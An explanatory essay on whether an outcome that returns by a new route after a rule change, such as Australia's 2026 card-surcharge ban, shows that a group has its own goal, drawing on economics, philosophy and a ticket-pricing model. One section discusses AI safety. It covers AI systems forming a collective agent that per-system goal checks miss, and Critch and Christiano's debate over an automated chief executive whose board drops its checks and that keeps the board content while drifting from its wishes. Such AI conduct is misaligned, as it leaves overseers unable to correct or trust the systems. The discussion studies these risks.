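# Does an outcome that returns after a rule change show that a group has a goal of its own?

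## What does it mean for an outcome to return after a rule change?

When a regulator bans a fee, sellers sometimes recover the lost revenue by raising their headline price. Suppose every café on a street adds a charge for card payments, and a regulator bans it. Each café still has to pay its bank for every card payment, so each owner raises the price of coffee, and card customers end up paying roughly what they paid before. Someone who saw only the prices might conclude that the cafés as a group were after that money and found another way to get it. Someone else might reply that each owner was covering a cost and that the group had no goal of its own.

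To argue about this, people need to distinguish the outcome from the route to it. The *outcome* is a measurable result, such as the total that card customers pay or the revenue that the café keeps. A *route* is a set of actions that produces it, such as adding a card charge or raising menu prices. A *rule change* closes a route by banning or capping those actions. It often leaves the *incentive* in place, which here is the bank's fee combined with the owner's wish to stay in profit. An outcome *returns by a new route* when it reappears after a rule change through actions that the rule does not cover. The return may be partial. The *share made up* is the percentage of what the rule removed that comes back by other routes. For example, a café that loses $100 a week to the ban and gets $60 back through its menu prices has made up 60 per cent.

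Something close to the café story happened across Australia on 1 October 2026. Since 2003 the Reserve Bank of Australia had required card networks to let merchants surcharge. It dropped that requirement, and eftpos, Mastercard and Visa banned surcharges from the same day. About 16 per cent of merchants had been surcharging, collecting around A$1.8 billion a year. The bank's *Review of Merchant Card Payment Costs and Surcharging* (2026) describes an imaginary shopper, Alice, who will pay similar amounts at those businesses after the change, "just in a different form, via the sticker price rather than a surcharge". Merchants who opposed the reform had made a similar point to the bank, objecting that prices would go up for everybody, however they paid. The return of the charge in sticker prices does not defeat one of the bank's aims, which was to let shoppers read the price off the label.

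What counts as a new route depends on what the rule covers. The Australian change does not cover weekend surcharges, booking fees or service fees, and in its *Frequently Asked Questions Removal of Card Payment Surcharges From 1 October 2026* (2026) the bank told businesses that they could reflect card costs in their overall pricing. New "service fees" soon appeared on bills, and Inside Retail's *New ‘service fees’ appear after card surcharge ban. Are they legal?* suggests checking what triggers the charge. If a fee appears only when the customer taps a card, it is the old surcharge under another name, and the business has broken the rule rather than found a way round it. Regulators can also write a broader rule from the start. When the UK government proposed to ban letting agents from charging fees to tenants, it included landlords and other third parties in the ban so that tenants would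 not pay "through the back door by other routes". The ban did not cover rent.

Whether an outcome returns also depends on which outcome is measured. The Straits Times' *Australia’s credit card-surcharge ban squeezes small retailers* reports that Ross Surace, co-owner of a Melbourne deli, plans to replace a 1.9 per cent surcharge with an extra 50 cents on a coffee and an extra dollar on a panini. A 1.9 per cent surcharge reaches 50 cents only on a bill of about A$26, so the increase on a single coffee is much larger than the surcharge it replaces. Surace said the increases just cover the lost surcharge, which may well be right if the surcharge applied to the whole menu and only two prices rise. In that case the deli's revenue returns to its earlier level, but a coffee bought by card costs more than before. Customers who pay cash also bear part of a cost they used to avoid.

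### Three explanations

If the outcome really has come back, the firms may still be *separate profit maximisers*, each choosing what is best for its own profit and taking the others' behaviour as given. The cafés raise their prices at the same time because they lost the same charge on the same day. No owner needs to know or care what the street as a whole earns. Early reports from Australia fit this picture, though a few interviews are weak evidence. Inside Retail's *Two weeks on, how are retailers absorbing card surcharges?* describes a Sydney café owner who had raised some menu prices but not the price of coffee, a bakery that was absorbing the cost until the new year, and a bookshop that had never surcharged and changed no prices.

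Economists call the point where such choices settle a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no member can gain by changing only its own choice. At a concert where everybody stands, anyone who sits down alone loses the view, so everybody stays standing, even though they would all be more comfortable if everyone sat. In a Nash equilibrium, each member's choice is a best response to the others' choices. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, define a best response as a choice that gives the highest expected value of the chooser's own objective, with everyone else's way of choosing held fixed.

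As the concert shows, an equilibrium can be a poor result for the people in it. In a market, what the firms are missing can be measured in *joint profit*, the sum of all their profits, which a single owner of all the firms would maximise. If one family owns both ice-cream vans on a beach, it will not cut the price at one just to draw customers from the other, because it would lose at the second van what it gained at the first. Two rival owners don't have this reason to hold back, and they will usually end up with lower prices and a smaller joint profit.

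Rivals can sometimes get part of the way to the family's price without merging. They do this through *coordination*, in which members keep to a jointly profitable pattern because each expects to lose by leaving it. Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road, and each owner can see the other's price. Either could cut the price this morning and win customers until lunch. But each expects the rival to match the cut by the afternoon, and both to earn less for weeks, so the price stays up. This is a *supra-competitive price*, which means a price above the Nash equilibrium price of a single round of competition, the price the stations would charge if today were the only day. With many days ahead, keeping the price high can itself be a Nash equilibrium even though each owner cares only about their own profit, because neither gains by breaking away alone.

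A price can rise and still be competitive. Once cafés can no longer charge separately for card costs, the coffee price that they would set if acting independently rises, so the higher price may be the competitive one under the new rule.

A *collective goal* is an objective that guides the group's joint behaviour and is not just a summary of its members' own objectives. A growers' cooperative comes fairly close to having one. Its board sets a target for the season, tells growers how much to sell and where, and keeps to the target while individual growers come and go. If the government closes one sales channel, the board looks for another, and a grower may follow the new plan even if it leaves the farm somewhat worse off. The street of cafés has no board, so anyone who credits it with a goal has to infer the goal from the pattern of behaviour, on the grounds that a system that reaches the same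 end by different means seems to be aiming at it. The risk is *redescription*, a statement about the group that predicts nothing beyond what the account of its members already predicts. For example, "the street wanted its money back" may be only a shorter way of saying that each café wanted its own money back.

### Did the outcome come back at all?

These explanations matter only once someone has shown that the outcome came back, and that changed behaviour brought it back rather than a cost shock or an existing trend. Both are hard to show. Australian consumer prices rose 0.5 per cent in October 2026, the first month of the surcharge ban, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Consumer Price Index, Australia, October 2026* (2026). That rise does not by itself show that businesses moved the lost surcharges into their prices. Fuel costs jumped 6.3 per cent that month on higher oil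 prices, as The Straits Times' *Australian inflation hots up in October, core hits two-year high* (2026) reported. Fuel does not explain the whole rise, since a core measure that left it out also rose 0.5 per cent, but annual inflation had been climbing since July, before the ban began.

The ban's likely effect is too small to pick out of the national index. Information Age's *Goodbye, credit card surcharges* reports a central bank estimate that measured inflation would rise once, by about 0.1 per cent, if merchants built every surcharge into their prices. Over the preceding year, the monthly change had ranged from a fall of 0.7 per cent to a rise of 1.1 per cent. The index had never counted surcharges, so a shop that moves its surcharge into its prices raises measured inflation even if its customers pay exactly what they paid before. On the day surcharges ended, the central bank also lowered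 the caps on some of the fees behind merchants' card costs. If a shop's prices then rise by less than its old surcharge, the owner may have absorbed part of the cost or may have paid lower fees.

British letting fees show why we should not assume that an outcome has returned. Before the ban on tenant fees, the letting agents' trade body Propertymark predicted that agents would pass the lost fees on to landlords, who would recoup them "inevitably through higher rents". Rents are now much higher, and estate agents cite them as proof that the Tenant Fees Act 2019 has failed, according to The Negotiator's *Property industry rejects Tenant Fees Act ‘success’ claim*. Higher rents would prove that only if rents would have been lower without the Act. *Avenging the tenants* (Bakker and Datta, 2024) combined data on agents' fees with property listings and estimated that agents absorbed 70 per cent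 of the cost of the cap and recovered the other 30 per cent from landlords.

A comparison group helps to distinguish the effect of a rule change from a trend. Scotland confirmed its ban on letting agent fees in late 2012, when England had none. Shelter's *Letting agent fees ban is great news* (2016) compares official rent figures for the two countries. Rents rose at about the same rate in both for two years after the Scottish change, and Scottish rent inflation then slowed markedly from 2015. If the fees had returned as higher rents, Scottish rents should have risen faster than English ones. This evidence is suggestive at best, because Shelter campaigns on housing and the two markets differ in more than one law, but it is still a better test than looking at high rents in England alone.

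### What hangs on the explanation

Once a regulator has established that an outcome has returned, what it should do next depends largely on why. If separate profit maximisers brought the outcome back, banning the next route may only send them to another, so the remedy has to change what they stand to gain or lose. The Reserve Bank of Australia did some of this. It lowered the caps on interchange fees, which a merchant's payment provider pays to the cardholder's bank, and lower fees leave merchants with less to recover. It expected the banks that issue cards to lose about A$660 million a year. Those banks told the regulator that they could make up the loss by cutting reward points, shortening interest-free periods or raising interest rates. The regulator answered that they had an incentive not to, because people use a worse card less often and the issuer then collects less interchange.

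Coordination calls for different treatment. A modest change in costs leaves the fear of retaliation standing, so the authority has to make retaliation less likely or less effective, for instance by helping in a new competitor or by making secret price cuts easier to offer. The two diagnoses can even pull a single measure in opposite directions. From October 2026 Australia's large acquirers, the firms that process card payments for merchants, have to publish their fees every quarter so that merchants can shop around. Among separate profit maximisers that should sharpen competition. Among coordinating firms the same figures could help each one notice when another had broken ranks. (Nobody has to believe that Australian acquirers coordinate to see the difficulty.)

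If the group has a collective goal, the authority has to deal with the group as a whole. Fining or replacing one member will achieve little if the objective survives and the other members work around the change. The authority would have to find whatever maintains the objective, perhaps a board or a common set of instructions, and change or remove it. If the cafés merely share a cost, an investigator would waste a good deal of time looking for such a thing.

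The same question arises in AI safety. Jørgensen and colleagues describe as a key challenge the possibility that several simpler AI systems might inadvertently form a collective agent, with capabilities and goals distinct from those of any member. If that can happen, checking each system's goals separately may not be enough. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes dangerous goals that emerge in a group from dangerous capabilities that emerge there. It treats a group's objectives as supervening on those of its members, which means that the group's objectives cannot differ unless something in the members' objectives differs too. This does not require any member to hold the group's goal.

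Many harms in such networks would need no collective goal. Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of individually rational AI agents that rapidly exhaust a common resource under competitive pressure, which resembles the standing concert crowd but with higher stakes. Calling an outcome "emergent" does not show that the group has a goal either. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) uses "emergent behaviour" for behaviour that arises from the interaction of a system's parts and that nobody could deduce from the parts individually. A traffic jam arguably qualifies, though no one thinks traffic has a goal. Suppose that a company forbids its pricing agents one tactic and their prices drift back up through another. The drift may be emergent even if the agents remain separate profit maximisers. The company can investigate by running the same agents again with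 different payoffs, which a regulator cannot do with a street of cafés.

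## Why might a return by a new route suggest a goal?

If a customer finds the front door of a shop locked and walks round to the side entrance, we conclude that the customer wanted to get in, because they changed their route to reach the same place. People who credit a market with a goal reason in much the same way when an outcome returns by a new route.

The psychologist William James gave the classic statement of this reasoning in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings fly towards a magnet, and an onlooker might think they love it. But if someone covers the magnet's poles with a card, the filings press against the card and never move round its edge. Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, soon climbs it or finds another way to her. Similarly, air bubbles that rise into an upturned jar of water stay trapped under the glass, while a frog explores, swims back down and escapes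 under the rim. Romeo and the frog can change their path to reach the same end, whereas the filings and bubbles follow a fixed path and reach the end only if nothing blocks it. James took the pursuit of future ends, and "the choice of means for their attainment", as the mark of a mind.

A rule change is an obstacle, like the wall in William James's example. Romeo finds a way around a wall to reach Juliet, while iron filings drawn to a magnet stay pressed against a card that blocks them. James held that new conditions change what an intelligent agent does but not the end it reaches, whereas with inorganic matter they change the end as well. If a rule change stops café owners from adding card charges, and they raise their menu prices and take the same money, the cafés as a group look more like Romeo than like the filings.

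One case in James's chapter is even closer to that of a group, because a different part of the body takes over the work. Physiologists of his day put acid on the right knee of a headless frog, and the frog wiped it off with its right foot. When they amputated that foot, the frog would often wipe the acid off with its left foot. Two of them, Pflüger and Lewes, argued that a mere mechanism could not do this. They reasoned that if the acid mechanically triggered only the right leg, the stump would wave in the air, as sometimes happened, and the left leg would stay still. Someone who thinks groups have goals could argue similarly about a market in which one set of firms can no longer use its method and another set brings the price back.

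James reported the frog experiments to show which test physiologists relied on, but declined to judge whether the physiologists' conclusion was right. He also warned that blind mechanism can produce useful results, as most people suppose it does in digestion and plant growth.

The biologist Michael Levin has applied James's criterion to groups of cells. He and his colleagues disturbed the layout of tadpoles' faces and found that, as the animals matured, the eyes and jaws moved along unusual paths and mostly ended up where a normal frog has them. Levin's interpretation is that the cells together pursue a target, the shape of a frog's face, that no single cell could represent. This is probably the best support for the collective reading, because a cell gets nothing for itself from a well-placed eye, so the result is hard to explain by each cell's self-interest. Self-interest easily explains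 the behaviour of a street of cafés, where each owner keeps the money from a higher coffee price.

### Systems that only settle

In the mid-twentieth century, some philosophers tried to state the test without mentioning minds, so that it would cover a kidney or a steam engine as well as a person. According to Samir Okasha's *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), Ernest Nagel built on work by Gerd Sommerhoff and settled on two main signs of a goal-directed system. *Persistence* means that the system keeps to its goal despite disturbances by compensating for them. *Plasticity* means that it can reach the goal by different paths and from many starting points.

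Nagel's standard example was the water in a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. The kidneys remove water from the blood faster when the animal drinks, and the muscles release more water into it when the animal sweats. A price that recovers after a ban also seems to show persistence. If it can recover through menu prices in one shop and a service fee in another, it seems to show plasticity as well.

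A marble in a bowl also returns by new routes. It rolls back to the bottom however hard and in whatever direction you flick it, as long as it stays in the bowl. Mark Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls this the equilibrium problem. Many things return to a resting state after a disturbance, and hardly anyone thinks they all have goals. Nagel accepted that if they all counted as goal-directed, the term would apply to nearly every process and would be useless. The problem is serious for markets because economists often explain prices by the point at which they settle. A price that returns because each firm gains by moving it back may be more like the marble than the frog.

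Nagel's solution was a further condition, which he took from Sommerhoff and which goes by the name of *orthogonality*. The variables that govern the system must be independent, so that the value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others. The condition seems to exclude the marble, because simple physical law ties the force that pulls it back to its position in the bowl. But Nagel left it unclear which variables had to be independent, and Bedau found trouble with each way of filling this in:

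- If the system needs two independent variables of any kind, a plain pendulum fails. Hang the weight from a rubber band that stretches with the temperature, though, and the pendulum passes.
- If it needs two independent forces that restore the goal state, the rubber pendulum fails, but a steel pendulum with a magnet underneath passes.
- If those forces must also be coordinated, the kidneys and muscles fail, because each responds to the blood and neither to the other.
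- If the restoring forces must be independent of the disturbing ones, most real goal-directed systems fail, since a healthy kidney is one that matches its response to the disturbance.

Nagel's last version allowed the match between disturbance and response, provided that the system's own construction, and not the laws of nature alone, produced it. He had in mind the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that regulates the speed of a steam engine. If the governor is disconnected, the engine can run at any speed whatever the spread of the arms. Once it is connected, the two change together, which holds the engine steady. Bedau replied that the marble's return also depends on construction, since the marble no longer rolls back if the bowl is smashed.

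The café street example has the same difficulty. If the banks stopped billing cafés for card payments, the owners would have no card cost to recover through higher menu prices. So the return does depend on how people have arranged things. But the arrangement is a separate bill to each café, and cancelling it seems closer to smashing the bowl than to unhooking a governor.

Nagel gave another example of how easily things can be described in terms of goals. In *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, Patrick Suppes recalls Nagel's point that physicists can put even classical mechanics into the language of purposes. They use extremal principles, which pick out a body's actual path as the one that makes some quantity as small as possible, or at least stationary. A thrown ball has no goal, but this mathematically sound description makes it look as if the ball had compared the available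 paths and chosen the best.

Behaviour may be the wrong place to look for a goal. The biologist Ernst Mayr thought that a process is goal-directed when a program guides it, such as a set of instructions in the genes, and that the program must exist before the process starts. Nagel objected that nobody can observe the program, so people must use something else to judge whether a process is goal-directed. Okasha answers that Nagel confused how we can tell that something has a goal with what makes it true that it has one. A growers' cooperative has something like Mayr's program in its board's plan for the season, which an investigator could read before the first lorry left. For the cafés, an investigator has only the movement of prices as evidence. Okasha also doubts that Mayr and Nagel were entitled to assume that having a goal is an objective property. People may be projecting goals onto nature,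 either from bias or as a useful shorthand.

Even where there is a goal, an observer may identify the wrong one. Okasha discusses freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water over the course of a day. The philosopher Larry Wright argued that their goal is to keep the light around them steady, and biologists can test this with artificial lamps. The benefit comes from something that usually accompanies the light. Wright thought it was oxygen, while Okasha thinks it more likely that the plankton are avoiding predators. A regulator who watches prices could make a similar mistake about the Melbourne deli that added 50 cents to the price of a coffee. The price of a coffee bought by card went up, but the deli was trying to hold its revenue steady.

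### Outcomes that survive a change of cast

James's Romeo changes his methods but is the same person throughout. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) considers outcomes that also persist when different agents do the work. He calls a process among several agents a *robust agent-agnostic process* if it tends to reach its result regardless of which agent carries out which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. People at the front choose the way and people at the back follow, but who is at the front may change several times. Critch adds that if you want to keep one person away from the restaurant, it is sometimes easier to talk the whole group out of going.

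Unlike the walkers, who have agreed on where to eat, the companies in Critch's main example have not agreed on anything. He imagines that they compete with one another and adopt AI software to run their management. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind, so nearly all of them automate. They trade with one another faster than any government can follow, and eventually they use up resources that people need to stay alive. He then retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version software takes over the engineers' jobs before the managers', and in another the banks automate instead of losing their business to digital currencies.

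Critch explains this by a *control loop*, a feedback process that corrects departures from a course. The loop in his story is competitive pressure to produce. A company that automates late loses ground to companies that automated early, so the trend resumes whoever interrupts it. If this is right, a regulator who shuts down one company, or corrects the software of one, may achieve very little, because another company will take the next step. Critch thinks that such measures have their place but that people also need to reduce the pressure itself. This is about as strong as the case for looking at the whole system gets. (The stories are fiction, of course, and an author can make every version end alike. They help to show what a robust process would look like, but they are not evidence that one exists.)

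Critch nevertheless advises against treating these processes as agents, because he thinks it would confuse more than it would help. He sketches an informal definition for readers who want to try it anyway. A process would count as an agent if its boundary cut across the boundaries of the agents that make it up, and if it tended to keep working when someone interfered with one of them. He thinks descriptions in terms of companies and in terms of competitive pressure are compatible, much as chemistry and biology both describe the human body.

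Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), challenged the story in the comments. Critch had written that each company's objective could loosely be called maximising production. Christiano asked how such a goal could operate if no agent in the story cared about it, and why firms that were working for their shareholders would stop delivering anything to them. He agreed that competition makes firms produce and invest a great deal, but said that it makes people do that too and doesn't determine what anyone does with the proceeds. He saw two ways something in the system could have come to value production for its own sake. Someone might have built an AI that failed to do what its owner wanted, which is an ordinary alignment failure. Or a new agent with its own goals might have formed across several actors, but Critch had not explained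 how that would happen.

Christiano also thought that the pressure was too weak to do what the story needed. Suppose that everyone else saves 99 per cent of their income and one person saves 95 per cent, spending the rest on things that matter to people. By the time the economy has grown ten-thousandfold, he estimated, that person's share of it will have fallen by about half. (If wealth grows in proportion to the share saved, the fall is nearer a third, which helps his case.)

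Critch answered that the story describes a failure to bargain. An automated chief executive at first checks its decisions with the board. This slows the company down, so the board tells the executive to stop checking. Every board would prefer that all companies keep the checks, but no board wants its company to be the only one that does. Christiano replied that a chief executive is plainly misaligned if it keeps the board content while drifting away from what the board really wants. They did not resolve this, and part of the disagreement seems to be about how well an AI system has to serve its owner to count as aligned.

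Later in the exchange, Critch suggested more boldly that the production-minded parts of two rival societies might cooperate better than the societies themselves do. That would come much closer to a collective goal. Christiano asked for an example and could not think of one himself. An American manufacturer that gives its know-how to Chinese rivals earns less than one that sells it, so competition would tend to eliminate the firm that gives it away. Critch pointed out that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both gained by it, but each would then be agreeing for its own benefit. Critch's explanation of the missing board checks also requires only boards with ordinary aims and bad incentives.

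### Is the purpose of a system what it does?

The management consultant Stafford Beer went from outcome to goal much more directly, with the slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does" (POSIWID). The slogan makes most sense in light of his job. In Scott Alexander's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (2025), one reader explains that consultants constantly hear clients defend a failing system by repeating what it is supposed to achieve. Another reader quotes a less catchy version, that people should not call something a system's purpose if the system never achieves it.

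Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, criticized the slogan in April 2025 by taking it literally. The purpose of a cancer hospital that cures two-thirds of its patients would be to cure two-thirds of them. The purpose of the Ukrainian army would be to get stuck in a stalemate with Russia, and the purpose of New York's buses would be to emit carbon dioxide. He thinks all of these are obviously false. The hospital tries to cure everyone, but cancer is hard to cure, and the buses emit carbon dioxide as a side effect of moving people.

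In his answers to readers, Alexander added a test based on prediction. If the hospital aimed at a cure rate of 66 per cent, its managers would worry when a good year threatened to push the rate up to 70, and they might look for ways to lower it. No hospital behaves like this. A hospital that can raise its cure rate cheaply and without much trouble will eventually do so, as we would expect if it wanted to cure as many people as possible.

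The test counts against Beer's slogan but is more favourable to the collective reading of a market. Under the slogan, any regular outcome is a purpose. When somebody pushes an outcome away and it comes back by a new route, that is at least the kind of behaviour we would expect if there were a goal. If a hospital undid every improvement in its cure rate, by a different method each time, we would be right to suspect that it had the goal of keeping the rate from rising.

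Many readers defended a weaker form of the slogan. They argued that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, perhaps that purpose matters less than a hidden one the system is achieving. Alexander agrees that this is worth considering but objects to treating it as the only possibility, since the problem may be hard, or several groups may have conflicting aims. In San Francisco, as he understands it, some organisations try to build shelters for homeless people, while others try to stop the police from forcing people into shelters. Both do more or less what they claim, and their efforts partly cancel out. Anyone who treats them as a single system whose purpose is to preserve homelessness will understand the situation less well than before.

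Persistent failure is better evidence of a hidden purpose when somebody knew about the outcome, could have changed it and would have lost little by doing so. Even then, it is evidence about that person or body. If a housing minister quietly blocks every plan to build, we learn something about the minister but little about the housing system, which also includes builders who want to start work.

One reader proposed asking whether a system would switch if it could have the good effect without the bad one. Alexander found the test interesting but saw a difficulty. Suppose a charity could help just as many people without paying its chief executive. The board, the donors and the junior staff might favour this change, but the chief executive might not. If the charity's conduct is a compromise among these people, there may be no answer to what the charity itself would do.

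### Whose goal is it?

Donella Meadows, an environmental scientist who wrote about systems, might seem to agree with Beer. One of Alexander's readers quotes her advice to work out a system's purpose by watching it for a while, and to give its behaviour more weight than its stated goals. The reader also says that some systems seem to adapt and keep moving towards an end even when people push against them.

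But Meadows argued that policies often fail to shift an outcome because separate actors each pull the same quantity towards a goal of their own. She called this *policy resistance*. Drug users want a plentiful supply, the police want a small one, and dealers want prices that keep them in business. If the police seize more at the border, the street price rises, smuggling pays better, and dealers put more effort into getting past the patrols. Supply recovers, perhaps to a level none of the parties would have chosen.

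She also discussed Romania, where the government banned most abortions in the 1960s because it wanted a larger population. Births rose sharply and then, over the following years, fell most of the way back, largely because women turned to illegal and often dangerous abortions. The birth rate recovered from a large disturbance by a new route. We can explain this by supposing only that many couples each wanted a small family. No couple had to care about the national birth rate, or even know what it was.

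A group can show both of Nagel's signs even when only its members have goals. Consider a theatre audience leaving after a play. If a steward closes one exit, people leave by another, and if some friends stop to talk in the aisle, the others go round them. The theatre still empties, no matter who reaches the doors first. Since we already know that each person wants to go home, saying that the audience wants the theatre to be empty would mostly redescribe what we know.

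The two descriptions lead to different predictions if someone has fallen asleep in the back row. A group that wanted an empty theatre would send somebody to wake the sleeper, whereas people who want to get home will mostly walk past. The headless frog was impressive for a related reason, since it used its left foot to deal with acid on its right knee. On the café street, the closest equivalent of that left foot would be a café that had never charged extra for cards. It lost nothing through the ban, so if it raised its prices anyway, it might seem to be making up for its neighbours' loss, but it could also be raising them because fewer customers will leave over a price rise when the café next door has raised its prices too.

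## What do separate profit maximisers do when one route is closed?

A café owner who raises prices because the café next door has just done so is still pursuing only their own café's profit. People who doubt that markets have goals think that owners like this one could be enough to make an outcome return after a rule change. Each firm has a set of options, and each option would bring in a certain profit, given what the other firms are doing. A rule change removes one option and leaves the profit from the others unchanged. The firm then takes the most profitable option that remains. If that option makes money in much the same way as the old one, the outcome returns at every firm that faced the same rule, and the explanation doesn't need to include anything about the group.

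Once we put numbers on the list of options, we can use the objection to predict how much of an outcome should come back, and sometimes it predicts that none will. Without those numbers, "firms do the next best thing" seems to fit whatever happens.

### How much of a banned fee comes back?

Suppose a company sells theatre tickets online. Each ticket costs it $20, and it charges a headline price *p* and a booking fee *f*. Its rivals' prices stay fixed. The number of tickets it sells in a day is

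q = 100 − p − tf

where *t* is the weight that buyers give the fee. If t is 1, an extra dollar on the fee puts off as many buyers as an extra dollar on the price. If t is 0.5, it puts off half as many, perhaps because buyers see the fee only at the last step of the checkout. The company keeps p + f − 20 on each ticket, so its daily profit is

(p + f − 20)(100 − p − tf).

With t at 0.5, the company can add $1 to the fee, take 50 cents off the price, sell the same number of tickets and keep 50 cents more on each, so it would like to move as much as it can onto the fee. Suppose an earlier rule limits the fee to $20. The company charges the full $20, so its profit is p(90 − p). This is largest when p is 45, when the company sells 45 tickets and earns $2,025.

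Now a regulator bans the fee. The profit becomes (p − 20)(100 − p), which is largest when p is 60. The company sells 40 tickets and earns $1,600. Its headline price has risen by $15, which makes up 75 per cent of the lost $20 fee.

To get the share for any t, consider what happens when the company raises its price by a very small amount. It gains that amount on every ticket it sells, and it loses its margin on the few buyers who leave. At the best price the gain and the loss are equal, so

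100 − p − tf = p + f − 20, which gives p = 60 − (1 + t)f/2.

Without the fee, the best price is 60. The ban therefore raises the price by (1 + t)f/2, which makes up a share (1 + t)/2 of the lost fee.

| Weight on the fee (t) | Price with a $20 fee | Price after the ban | Share made up | Profit before | Profit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50 | $60 | 50% | $2,500 | $1,600 |
| 0.5 | $45 | $60 | 75% | $2,025 | $1,600 |
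| 1 | $40 | $60 | 100% | $1,600 | $1,600 |

The formula adds two effects. Losing $20 of fee income on each ticket is like a $20 rise in costs, and a company facing this straight-line demand passes on half of any rise in costs, so it raises its price by $10. Buyers also no longer pay a fee that they counted as $10 when t was 0.5, and the company raises its price by half of that, another $5.

A regulator who looked at profit instead of price would see a much weaker return to the earlier level. If the company had left its price at $45 after the ban, it would have earned $1,375, or $650 less than before. Raising the price to $60 recovers $225 of that loss, about 35 per cent.

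The 75 per cent also depends on rivals standing still. Suppose instead that there are two such companies, that both lose the fee, and that half of the buyers who leave one over a higher price go to the other. Each company now gains some customers when the other raises its price, so each can raise its own a little further. When both have settled on their best responses, the share made up is about 83 per cent. If a single owner ran both companies, it would charge more than the rivals do, both before and after the ban, but the share would go back to 75 per cent. A regulator who took the larger return as a sign of common purpose would have it backwards. (All of these figures assume straight-line demand, and a curved demand would give others.)

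### When should nothing come back?

Separate profit maximisers should sometimes recover little or none of the profit they lose to a ban. The simplest case is when the banned action has no close substitute. If a council stops a village shop from selling fireworks, the shop has nothing else that people will come in for on the same night, so it loses most of the money fireworks brought in.

Sometimes the firm has an alternative but has already used it to its limit. If the law had capped the ticket company's headline price at $45, the company would already have been charging $45 before the ban and could not have raised the price afterwards. With a cap of $50, the price could rise by $5, and the share made up would be 25 per cent.

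Buyers can also set the limit. Suppose a perfume maker pays the ticket company $200 a day for a banner on the ticket company's website, and a regulator bans such banners. The headline price was already at its most profitable level, and the ban doesn't change that level because the banner money didn't depend on how many tickets the company sold. Raising the price would only lose more money. So a profit maximiser should raise its price if it loses a fee on every ticket, but not if it loses a fixed sum, even if the two losses are equally large. We would expect firms that simply wanted their money back to try to recover both.

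### Do the firms have to maximise?

Real owners don't set prices by solving equations. Robert Hall and Charles Hitch argued in 1939 that businessmen use a rule of thumb based on the full costs of production, as Levallois recounts in *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (2008). Suppose the ticket company's owner has always wanted each ticket to bring in $65, which is $20 to cover its cost plus a customary $45. When the fee goes, the owner raises the headline price from $45 to $65 and recovers the whole fee. The company then earns $1,575 a day, only $25 less than the best it could do. The owner is right to raise the price but gets the amount wrong, and the loss is so small that the owner may never notice it.

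The economist Armen Alchian went further in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), arguing that economists can predict how an industry responds to a change even if no firm responds to it. Firms that make a profit survive, whatever their reasons for acting as they do, and firms that keep making losses disappear. A firm can survive without doing its best, as long as it does better than its existing competitors.

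He asked the reader to imagine thousands of travellers setting out from Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict that travellers will soon be moving only on that road, because everyone else will have run out of fuel. If someone then moves the petrol to a different road, the travellers stranded there can start again, and those on the first road come to a stop. Traffic has moved to the new road although no traveller has changed course, and from the air this would look much like Romeo going round the wall.

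In a more realistic case, wages rise and every businessman tells an interviewer that he hasn't adjusted his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour per machine still have lower costs, so more of them survive, and the average firm then uses less labour. Alchian concluded that questionnaires could not settle whether economic theory was right about wages, because individual motivation and foresight were sufficient but not necessary for this result.

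If the same thing happened after a fee ban, ticket companies with low headline prices would close, companies that had always charged more would take over their customers, and average prices would rise. This kind of return is distinctive because it takes time, needs a good mix of firms to begin with, and doesn't require the surviving firms to change their own prices. The Sydney café owner's response to the surcharge ban was different, because the owner raised some menu prices within two weeks. Firms also copy whatever seems to be working for others, and Alchian thought that many customary mark-ups began this way. Copying would make the return quicker and make firms look more alike, as if they had agreed on something.

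Selection does not guarantee the best price, or the 75 per cent. Alchian thought an economist might be "pushing his luck too far" in arguing that trial and survival would lead firms to the action that perfect foresight would have picked. The market can select only from what firms try. A ticket company that earns $1,575 when $1,600 was possible will probably survive, especially if competition is weak. Alchian did not deny that people in business have purposes, but he left purposes out at first to see how much of the pattern would remain without them.

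He also borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs should still be playing. Someone who met only those players might think they had a special gift. Similarly, a market where high prices have returned after three different rule changes looks purposeful, but we need to know in how many other markets prices stayed down after three new rules.

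### What if people choose at random?

Alchian's travellers each pick a road at random once, and only those on a road with fuel keep going. Gary Becker, another economist, showed in 1962 that random choice can respond to a change even when nobody drops out. In his setting, as Peck (2006) describes it in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, a consumer chooses at random from all the options the budget allows, each equally likely.

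Suppose a shopper has $60 a month for coffee and cake, always spends all of it, and splits it at random. At $3 a cup, the shopper can buy up to 20 coffees and will buy 10 on average. If the price rises to $4, the maximum falls to 15 and the average to 7.5. One shopper may well buy more coffee after the price rise, but a large crowd will almost certainly buy less. The shoppers' lost buying power explains only part of this fall. If each of them got another $10, enough to buy the old average basket at the new price, they would still buy only 8.75 coffees on average. Peck (2018) describes a spreadsheet exercise in which students can see some individuals buy more after a price rise while the market as a whole buys less.

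For producers, Becker needed a different limit. *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018), an essay by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, explains that Becker relied on the fact that producers cannot go on making losses for ever. To apply this limit to the ticket company, suppose each of a thousand towns has one such company, and each company picks its price at random from all the prices at which it would sell tickets without losing money. While the $20 fee covers the cost of the ticket, the price can be anything from $0 to $90, and the average is $45. After the ban, a company has to charge at least $20 to cover its cost, and it sells nothing at $100 or more, so the average rises to $60.

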